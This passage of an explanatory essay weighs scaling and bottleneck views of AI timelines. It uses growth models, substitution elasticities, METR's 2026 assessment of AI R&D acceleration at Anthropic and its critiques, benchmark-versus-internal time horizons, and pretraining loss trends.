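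*Tasks that resist automation* are a different obstacle, since no quantity of chips helps if AI can't do the task. Erdil stresses Moravec's paradox, that machines often find hard what people find easy, such as seeing and moving about. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at the automation start-up Mechanize, doubted that an intelligence explosion is plausible but expected explosive economic growth once AI can do the work.

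The economist Charles Jones calls a more general form of the argument "weak links". The space shuttle Challenger, for example, exploded in 1986 because rubber seals failed in the cold, however good its other parts were. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert. Jones thinks automating intelligence may well speed up economic growth, but he expects the large gains only after AI and robots have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

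*Ideas getting harder to find* would slow progress even if AI did all the research. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the equation

$$\dot{Q} = \bar{q}\,R^{\lambda}Q^{\phi}$$

where $Q$ is the stock of ideas, $\dot{Q}$ its growth per unit of time, $R$ the resources spent on research and $\bar{q}$ a constant. They take $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = -2$ from earlier work on research productivity. With these values, doubling the stock of ideas makes the next percentage gain cost eight times as much research.

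That looks far more pessimistic than Thomas Kwa's simplified model, in which doubling software efficiency makes the next gain at most twice as hard. The gap arises because the two models measure progress in different units. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a small rise in $Q$ produces a large rise in machine productivity, which grows as $Q^{4.13}$ in one version and $Q^{9.96}$ in another. Measured by machine productivity, their equivalent of Kwa's difficulty exponent $\beta$ is 3 divided by those exponents, or about 0.7 and 0.3. Both values fall within the range of 0.3 to 1 that Kwa allows, so the two models are close on this point.

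*Scarce data outside AI research* matters because AI learns fastest where examples are plentiful and a computer can check the answer, as in programming but not in running a kindergarten classroom. GATE leaves out the availability and quality of data. This omission is more serious for a forecast of the whole economy than for one of AI research, much of which is programming. Davidson's model can represent scarce data only indirectly, as a wider gap between 20% and 100% automation.

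The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus mainly on *slow adoption*. They regard AI as a "normal technology" whose effects depend on people learning skills and organisations changing how they work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says transformative effects will unfold "over decades". His example of slow adoption is the first AI systems that reasoned at length before answering. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes him as saying that, by OpenAI's own figures, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users were using these systems on a given day.

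Someone can accept all of that and still expect AI to be able to do a work-year of programming by 2029, since a capability can exist for years before most people use it. Davidson guessed that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, but that companies would take about ten years to deploy it across the economy. Slow adoption would delay AI research only if laboratories were slow to use their own tools, and they have less reason to be slow than anyone else.

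Narayanan and Kapoor extend their view to AI research, and don't expect self-improving AI to be an exception to the usual pattern. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe the core of their thesis as an account of causes, separate from any particular prediction of impacts. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) adds that the framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", though he isn't especially worried about self-improvement. This condition is sensible, but it leaves the scaling forecaster's question open, because she is trying to predict when the pace of AI research will suddenly change.

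### What happens when AI does 99% of the work?

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a program runs when engineers speed up only part of it. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does a share $f$ of it so quickly that the time hardly counts. People still need $100 \times (1-f)$ hours for the rest, so

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

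If AI does 50% of the work, the project goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes 10 times as fast, and at 99% it goes 100 times as fast. Going from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies the speed by 10, as much as going from 0% to 90%. Kwa's model in METR's research note uses this relationship without modification.

Both camps can find support in the formula. A bottleneck forecaster points out that automating half of all research only doubles its pace, and that if 5% of the work can never be automated, the speed-up never exceeds 20-fold. A scaling forecaster replies that $f$, the automated share, has kept rising, and that the last few percentage points bring the biggest gains.

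Amdahl's law is generous in one respect, since it assumes that everyone whose work AI takes over moves at once to the work that remains. Jones and Tonetti do a stricter calculation for the economy. They suppose that AI does some tasks infinitely well and hold the output of all the other tasks fixed, so freed workers add nothing elsewhere. Output then rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

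Here $s$ is the share of the economy's costs that went to the automated tasks, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set $\sigma$ at 0.3, which means tasks substitute poorly for one another.

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, and infinitely good software would add less than 1% to output. Cognitive work makes up an estimated third of the economy, and automating all of it would add 18%. If AI did 95% of everything, output would rise about 3.6-fold, whereas Amdahl's law gives 20-fold. GATE's users can choose between two extremes, in which displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or stop working altogether.

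These results depend heavily on $\sigma$. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, automating all cognitive work adds 50% to output instead of 18%, and with $\sigma$ at 0.75 it more than triples output. At 1 the gain has no limit. Jones and Tonetti report a separate 2025 estimate by Alwyn Young of 0.4 to 0.5 for machines and labour, which is some evidence for a low value. But all such estimates come from an economy where machines could do far less than they may soon do.

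Economists also disagree about how much AI will automate. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that it would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year.

### Can researchers stand in for chips?

For AI research, the most disputed substitution is between labour, whether human or AI, and computing power for experiments. Economists often write it as a constant-elasticity formula:

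$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

$Y$ is research output, $L$ is labour and $C$ is computing power, and all three equal 1 today. $\rho$ describes how well one input can replace the other. At $\rho = 1$, they are interchangeable. At 0, each doubling of labour raises output by the same percentage. Below 0, if computing power stays fixed, extra labour helps less and less as output approaches a ceiling. The more negative $\rho$ is, the lower the ceiling, and at the far extreme, adding one input does nothing without more of the other.

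Suppose AI multiplies research labour while the number of chips stays the same. Output then grows by these factors:

| $\rho$ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.15 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Two forecasters could agree on every trend in AI capability, and on the date when AI can do all of a laboratory's research, and still expect very different things to happen next. Automated researchers could speed up AI research many times over if $\rho$ is −0.15, but if $\rho$ is −2, they would make it only 41% faster, and any further speedup would require more chips.

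The equal weights in the formula are illustrative, and the ceilings depend heavily on them. Raising the weight on computing power from 50% to 80% lowers the ceiling at $\rho = -0.15$ from 102 to about 4.4. Every ceiling also rises over time as chips become more plentiful.

The AI Futures Model uses −0.15 as its median. According to Kwa, Eli Lifland avoided 0 because it would mean that infinite computing power gives infinite progress even with a fixed number of researchers, which he finds implausible. Kwa uses 0 and finds this less implausible, since he imagines that developers with unlimited chips could reach superintelligence within weeks. He also thinks the choice makes little difference, because the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he forecasts. The table supports this for 0 and −0.15, where a tenfold increase in labour gives 3.2 and 2.9 respectively,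 but not for −0.15 and −2. The value matters most in his fastest runs, in which AI coders multiply so quickly that each has far less computing power than a coder has today.

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Since $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, this corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −2.3, close to the value of about −2 that the AI Futures Model uses between coding tasks. So the economists and the AI forecasters nearly agree about how poorly one task substitutes for another, but they disagree about how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks.

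### Past bottlenecks and bent trends

Scaling forecasters can answer that people have often predicted barriers to AI progress, and developers have kept getting past them. Kwa says developers have scaled up, in turn, training on text, training on human ratings, reinforcement learning for agents, and the computing power models use while answering. He thinks one or two more things to scale up could keep progress going.

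*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) makes an economic version of this reply. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task at once, but companies have every reason to aim their research at whichever task is holding up the rest. The model also has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that specifically improves AI. Coey concedes that extensions to address these limits are much easier to suggest than to build. Another critique, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), forecasts earlier automation than Jones does and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

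Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates give this reply some support. They estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, US private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. The economy grew largely by removing one weak link after another, but growth stayed steady. In *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Conversable Economist asks what someone in 1970 would have predicted on learning that computing power would become 100 million times cheaper. Few would have guessed that growth would stay at about 2% a year, as it had through electrification, antibiotics and the car.

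The historical estimate is itself uncertain. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call heroic. They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that figure falls to 0.1 points.

Bottleneck forecasters reply, with good reason, that a trend lasts only as long as its inputs keep growing. Crox estimates that AI companies can increase their spending at the present rate only until about 2030. After that, each company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for the data centres to train its next AI system, and about as much again to offer it to customers. Kwa's model also assumes that growth in computing power slows after 2029, to 2-fold in 2030 and eventually 1.25-fold a year.

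Scaling forecasts therefore depend on AI automating a large part of research before the money runs short. If it doesn't, full automation takes much longer to reach. Davidson estimates that going from 20% automation to 100% requires 10,000 times as much effective compute. That takes less than four years if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and ten years if it grows 2.5-fold.

AI trends have bent before, but the two bends that Alexander identifies were both upward. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and time horizons began to grow faster around 2024. Anyone who had extended the earlier trends would have forecast progress too late.

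We may not be able to tell from the economy which side is right until very late. Jones and Tonetti ran their model with machines improving as they have across private business, and compared a future in which AI eventually does every task with one in which people keep 3% of tasks for good. Growth rises slowly in both futures and is indistinguishable between them for about 75 years. Then it explodes if AI does everything, but sinks towards 0.5% a year if people keep their 3%. When they assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and incomes become infinite around 2060.

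## Why did the evidence of 2026 not settle which model is right?

The economy may take decades to show which side is right, but an AI laboratory could show it much sooner, because AI already does a large part of the research there. METR examined one such laboratory, Anthropic, at length in the summer and autumn of 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Within three weeks, forecasters who had read the public report disagreed sharply about what it implied for 2027.

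### What METR saw at Anthropic

A small METR team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, working the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time posts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data included test scores for unreleased Anthropic systems. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free AI use for the work. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased AI.

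The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR concludes, more cautiously, that progress on well-specified tasks is probably about twice as fast as before, but its researchers would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

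The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' systems gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate what its systems could do, or its systems may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' systems.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and it thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when the speed-up began. The public report does not give METR's reasons for the 80% estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Publishing everything might not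 have ended the argument, because METR describes much of the missing evidence as having "multiple plausible interpretations", and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

### From a doubled pace to a 1.7-fold speed-up

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated for the AI Futures Project that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. METR's numbers give the same result. If the pace is 1.9 times the historical rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes the pace 1.72. Treating the speed-up as a multiplication gives $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74. The ends of METR's range matter more than the choice of method. AI's part is 1.24 if the pace rose only 1.3-fold, and 2.6 if it rose threefold.

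Lifland and colleagues judged that a 1.7-fold speed-up was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story, and their own AI Futures Model had given it low odds. They kept the model and its parameter ranges but discarded every simulated run without a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In the remaining runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the forecast later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters concluded that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development.

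Discarding runs finds the parameters that best fit the number, but it assumes that both the number and the model's equations are correct. A forecaster who doubts that AI caused 80% of the speed-up, or who expects computing power to limit what researchers can do, would get a different date from the same report.

### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

A laboratory that doubles its pace of progress has to more than double its research. If training compute is still growing at its old rate, better software has to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. Let $g_C$ and $g_S$ be the old growth rates of training compute and software, measured as logarithms. To double total growth, software has to improve faster by a factor of

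$$2 + \frac{g_C}{g_S}$$

In Thomas Kwa's simplified model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software 5-fold. At those rates, the factor is about 2.6. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates it at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so raising output 2- to 3-fold takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which may raise the requirement to about 10 times as much labour. She compares this tenfold increase to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would get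 in one another's way.

Her estimate is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported in October, but METR treated those reports as very loose evidence. They came from informal polls in which staff clicked emoji to show how much the newest AI sped up their own work. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) gave the staff's answers little weight because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. Its own research had also shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

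### Which bottlenecks does a 1.7-fold speed-up rule out?

If the 1.7 is right and computing power for experiments has grown as it did before, research output must be about 2.1 times its old level. The substitution formula, with equal weights on labour and computing power, gives the labour speed-up this requires for each value of $\rho$. It also gives the fastest possible pace of AI progress, relative to the old pace, if labour became unlimited while computing power kept its old growth rate.

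| $\rho$ | Labour speed-up needed today | Fastest possible progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | no limit |
| −0.15 | 4.9 | 64 times the old pace |
| −0.5 | 7.1 | 2.9 times |
| −2 | impossible | 1.26 times |

At $\rho = -2$, no amount of extra labour could have produced the speed-up, which agrees with Davidson's case against the most extreme bottleneck view. Moderate versions of that view survive because moving $\rho$ from 0 to −0.5 raises the labour speed-up needed today only from 4.5 to 7.1 in the table, a small difference given how rough the staff's own reports are. Yet without more chips, progress at −0.5 never reaches three times its old pace, whereas at 0 it has no limit.

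Even the extreme view is consistent with the low end of METR's range. If progress sped up only 1.3-fold and AI caused 80% of that increase, AI's contribution would be a 1.24-fold speed-up, just under the ceiling of 1.26 in the last row. A 4.7-fold labour speed-up would produce that 1.24-fold speed-up.

Davidson breaks AI's self-improvement into three links. More capable AI does more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research makes AI more capable. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, and the other two slightly stronger. If AI has not added much labour, Anthropic must have got more progress out of each unit of research, unless some other input, such as hiring or computing power for experiments, also sped up. More progress per unit of research would mean that the last link is the stronger one instead.

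### Could more chips explain it?

Karthik Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, now thinks that growth in computing power for experiments did speed up. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. If the latter had reached twice its usual level, a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Laboratories also have good reason to increase it, because extra chips bring larger gains when researchers are more productive. Tadepalli therefore expects experimental computing power to explain about as much of the speed-up as AI labour does.

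Tadepalli also doubts the labour figures. His earlier explainer used a sevenfold speed-up, which was enough to account for most of what METR measured. His figures imply that making every researcher $s$ times faster is worth about as much as employing $s^2$ times as many, so a sevenfold speed-up would be worth about 49 times the staff. Anthropic should then prefer dismissing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best AI, and Tadepalli suspects that its researchers would reject that trade.

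OpenAI has asked its own staff a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to keep using the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Keeping 60% of the staff corresponds to a speed-up of $\sqrt{1/0.6}$, or about 1.3. Tadepalli gets roughly the same figure from the answer about computing power, and calculates that a speed-up of that size would make overall progress only 10 to 12% faster.

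The 1.3 figure is too low as a measure of everything AI contributes because it is relative to GPT-5.2. That model came out in December 2025, after METR's baseline period ended, so the answers leave out whatever help researchers already got from it. The answers also come from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be slightly higher than 1.3. His two effects together, 1.24 from chips and about 1.11 from labour, make progress about 1.4 times as fast. That equals METR's estimate with all developers included but is well below 1.9.

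In Cotra's simple calculation, a full doubling requires the labour speed-up multiplied by the increase in experimental computing power to be about 6.7. If computing power is twice its usual level, researchers have to be 3.4 times as fast. If researchers are only 1.3 times as fast, computing power has to be about five times its usual level, which would be hard for a company to overlook. A mixture of the two seems most plausible, but the public evidence does not show the proportions.

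Tadepalli also argues that if strong internal AI decided who leads, a laboratory with weaker internal AI, such as Google, should fall further behind. Yet Google's newest public systems caught up with its rivals' within about six months. He concedes that a gap between the companies' unreleased systems may remain.

### A one-time gain that arrived late

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running page of comments, offers an explanation for the faster rise in AI scores that requires neither faster researchers nor more chips for experiments. It breaks the Epoch Capabilities Index down by company. The industry's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when AI systems that reason at length appeared, but that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores kept to their earlier trend until late 2025, then also began to rise about twice as fast. Each company's scores followed a roughly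 straight line before its change and a steeper one after it.

No one credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because agents were too weak to help much. The simplest explanation of Anthropic's speed-up may therefore be that it got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year later. If AI assistance had then doubled the pace again, the industry's best scores should now be rising four times as fast as before 2024, but nostalgebraist sees only one doubling at each company.

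METR's assessment is partly compatible with this, since METR also thinks that other factors mattered more in late 2025. The two differ over what has kept the pace up since then. METR believes that AI became the main cause, but the material Anthropic removed includes the evidence for that. Anthropic's own researchers give different explanations in the assessment. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), two of the eleven researchers quoted name hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. Another favours a factor other than AI, which Anthropic blacked out.

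dprkay also redrew METR's graph in several ways. Claude Mythos Preview was far better than the systems before it, so part of the rise could be a single jump from one larger system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, whose title refers to recursive self-improvement, accepts that someone looking only at public systems could see a jump and no other change, but holds that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased systems rule this out. dprkay found that a jump plus a line 1.63 times as steep as before fits well. So does a jump followed by a ten-week delay and a line 1.69 times as steep. These slopes are lower than METR's 1.9 because the jump absorbs some of the rise.

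A forecast depends heavily on whether the cause was a jump, a late gain or a self-reinforcing process. A jump adds its points once. Reinforcement learning could keep the line steep until developers can't expand it further, and dprkay suspects that it already takes up too much of training compute to double again. If AI caused the speed-up, each improvement should bring the next one sooner. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, and this acceleration has prompted the same dispute.

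### Do benchmarks overstate what AI can do in a laboratory?

AECI, like the index it copies, is built from benchmarks, and a laboratory's work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves AI systems to users.

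Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these figures, and similar ones from Google, with the time horizons that benchmarks suggest. For the AI systems the companies actually used, he finds that the benchmark-based horizon at 80% success is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The *AI 2027* story overshoots them by a factor of more than 110. The index score of the best AI system available on 1 September converts to a time horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would make OpenAI's internal 80% horizon about 12 minutes. He also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

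The gap is real, but its size depends heavily on the choice of 80%. Suppose the 80% horizon on a success curve is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. If 15% of real tasks fail whatever their length, for instance because the agent lacks a permission or the request was unclear, the 50% horizon shrinks by a third, while the 80% horizon shrinks to a fifth of its former length. If more than 20% of tasks fail this way, the agent has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. Naam addresses the objection about impossible tasks in an addendum, but without knowing how common they are, nobody can say how much of his ratio comes from them.

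At 50% success the gap is much smaller, but still large enough to matter a great deal for the work-year forecast. On the same illustrative curve, OpenAI's 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours. METR's tests of an early version of Mythos Preview in March gave a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is six or more times as long.

On that curve, the rise in success rate from 23% to 46% in seven months corresponds to a horizon about 3.4 times as long, or one doubling every four months. Horizons on METR's benchmark have been growing at about the same pace. Steeper or flatter curves put the doubling time between roughly three and six months. So by this measure, performance on work inside OpenAI lags well behind the benchmarks but improves about as fast, as a forecaster who extrapolates trends would expect.

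That calculation also has a weakness, because staff choose which tasks to hand over. The success rate can stay constant while AI improves if staff hand over harder work, and a rise in the rate can overstate progress if they learn to give agents the tasks that suit them.

Results on tasks that depend on judgement support the bottleneck view. In the November tests by Kinniment and colleagues, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. AI systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In September, OpenAI warned that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not keep up with the company's figures for code written and experiments run. A forecaster who thinks judgement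 is the hardest remaining task can accept the rise from 23% to 46% and still expect full automation to take a long time.

### Two answers from one dataset

Older and more public data might settle how well labour replaces computing power if missing evidence were the only problem. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this using estimates of staff, pay and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ from how much laboratories changed their ratio of chips to researchers when relative prices changed. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to salaries, a laboratory that can easily use chips in place of people will buy many more chips per researcher, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change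 its mix.

They did the calculation with two measures of computing power. When they counted all of a laboratory's research computing power, $\sigma$ came out at about 2.6, which makes $\rho$ about 0.6. Ten times as much labour with the same chips would give 4.6 times as much research, and adding more labour would keep increasing research without limit. When they instead measured computing power by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the largest AI systems, $\sigma$ came out at about zero, so extra labour would add nothing without more chips.

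Which of the two models is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments on small systems, and data on staff and spending can't show this. Four companies over ten years are also a small sample.

### When the causes move together

Every dispute in this section has the same structure. Suppose research output is $Y = L^a C^b$, where $L$ is labour and $C$ is computing power, and both double every year. Output then grows by a factor of $2^{a+b}$ a year, so a forecaster can measure $a+b$ very precisely and still know nothing about $a$ or $b$ separately. For example, a model with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$ fits the past perfectly, and so does one with the values swapped. But if labour increases tenfold while computing power stays fixed, the first model predicts that output will be 7.9 times as high, while the second predicts a rise of only 26%.

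Something similar happened at Anthropic around the end of 2025. AI got better at coding, the staff probably grew, and reinforcement learning and computing power for experiments may have expanded. More months of the same data won't separate these causes if they keep rising together.

A laboratory could separate the effects of AI and chips with an experiment. For a month, it could have some randomly chosen teams use last year's AI with their usual chips, and others use the newest AI with half their chips. Comparing the teams' output would give separate estimates of $a$ and $b$. The experiment would be expensive, and dprkay guesses that improvements in pretraining take three to six months to show up in the scores. The laboratory would therefore have to judge teams by an earlier measure, such as how many of their ideas survive testing at larger scale.

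Easier measurements would help with particular disputes. A monthly record of the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments, even as a multiple of its own trend, would test Tadepalli's explanation directly. Asking staff at both companies the same question, with work without any AI as the baseline, would show how much of the gap between 1.3 and 12 comes from the wording. For the benchmark dispute, OpenAI could rerun old research tasks with each new AI system, after marking those that no agent could have completed.

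nostalgebraist's explanation makes a prediction that anyone can check on the public index. If a late gain from reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's speed-up, its scores should go on rising along the new line, or flatten once the gain runs out. If AI is now doing the work, the line should get steeper again in 2027, unless computing power has already begun to hold the researchers back.

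## What is not understood about how AI abilities arise?

Even if an experiment separated the effects of researchers and chips at Anthropic, the results would not be enough to predict what the next AI system will be able to do. Developers use computing power, data and research to lower a language model's pretraining loss. They then train the model further so that it can solve problems, and people try to get useful work out of it. Forecasters know a good deal about how computing power lowers loss and much less about the later steps.

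### From computing power to loss

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss $L$ fell as a power of the computing power $C$ used in training:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Using ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89. A developer who starts at a loss of 2.00 and uses ten times more computing power every year would reach 1.78, then 1.59, then 1.42. Each fall is smaller than the last, so the loss curve should flatten out when computing power grows steadily.

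Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and concluded that developers had been building networks too large for the amount of text they trained on. They fitted this equation:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters in the network and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The loss cannot fall below 1.69, because no language model can predict text perfectly. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the equation gives a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla used about the same computing power, with a quarter of the parameters and almost five times the text, and the equation gives a loss of 1.94. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on most tests.

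These laws are fitted curves, and nobody has derived their exponents from a generally accepted theory. In 2024 Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and a colleague refitted DeepMind's data and raised the estimated floor on the loss from 1.69 to about 1.82, which leaves less room for further scaling to lower it.

The method still works very well for planning a single training run. A developer trains several small language models, fits the curve to their losses and uses it to predict the loss of the large one. Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a language model will be after pretraining.

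A curve holds for one recipe and one kind of data, but developers keep changing both. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much each change had mattered. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small language models on combinations of the two. Because the training text varied, they couldn't compare the models by loss and used ten fairly easy tests instead. Six years of better data had the same effect as 12 times the computing power, compared with 3.7 times for better recipes.

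Together that is a 44-fold gain, or about 1.9-fold a year, well below the threefold yearly gain in algorithms that upset Cotra's 2020 forecast. One likely reason is that Patel and Han's language models were trained with only about $10^{19}$ operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. They point out that the main benefit of better recipes may have been to make very large training runs possible. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design that activates only part of the network for each token might save 10% of the computing power in a small run and 75% in one a hundred thousand times larger, so someone who tested it only at small scale would miss most of the saving.

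A forecaster can predict the loss from a known training recipe with some confidence, but not when someone will find a better recipe or whether a run ten times larger than any before it will work.

### Seven times faster

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 language models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen sample of its own code. Laboratories rarely release such figures. OpenAI's chief scientist presents the data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, these losses are some of the best data a forecaster could have.

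The published figure is log-perplexity, which is pretraining loss under another name. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the language model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the OpenAI figures, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it. This means that the typical probability that OpenAI's language models gave to the correct token rose by 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. On these lines, five and a half months of 2026 brought as much progress as the previous three years or more.

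Scaling laws predict a flattening curve, so a curve that suddenly gets steeper needs an explanation. Under a pure power law, the slope becomes seven times as steep only if the logarithm of computing power grows seven times as fast. If OpenAI's effective pretraining compute had been growing 13-fold a year, the pace Thomas Kwa assumes in his model for the start of 2026, it would have had to start growing 63-million-fold a year, which is absurd. If it had only been doubling each year, it would have had to start growing 128-fold a year, which is enormous but imaginable as a short burst. The sevenfold figure is easiest to explain if OpenAI's pretraining had hardly been improving beforehand.

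Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Only GPT-4.5, a larger system, stood out. Loss began improving again with GPT-5.3.

A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) builds the obvious explanation from public information. OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a system code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The language model behind GPT-6.2 came about five or six months after Spud, enough time for one very large training run of three or four months or several overlapping ones. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used chips it had been unable to put to good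 use before. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out of its report.

The explanation can be tested in 2027. If the progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 is spread evenly over the four years between them, METR's lines fall by about 0.047 a year, which is twice the old pace and less than a third of the new one. A forecaster who believes that OpenAI was catching up should expect the curve to fall by about 0.05 in 2027. One who believes that AI research automation is now driving pretraining should expect a fall of 0.16 or more. Pachocki leans towards faster progress. He thinks AI could help bring about a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

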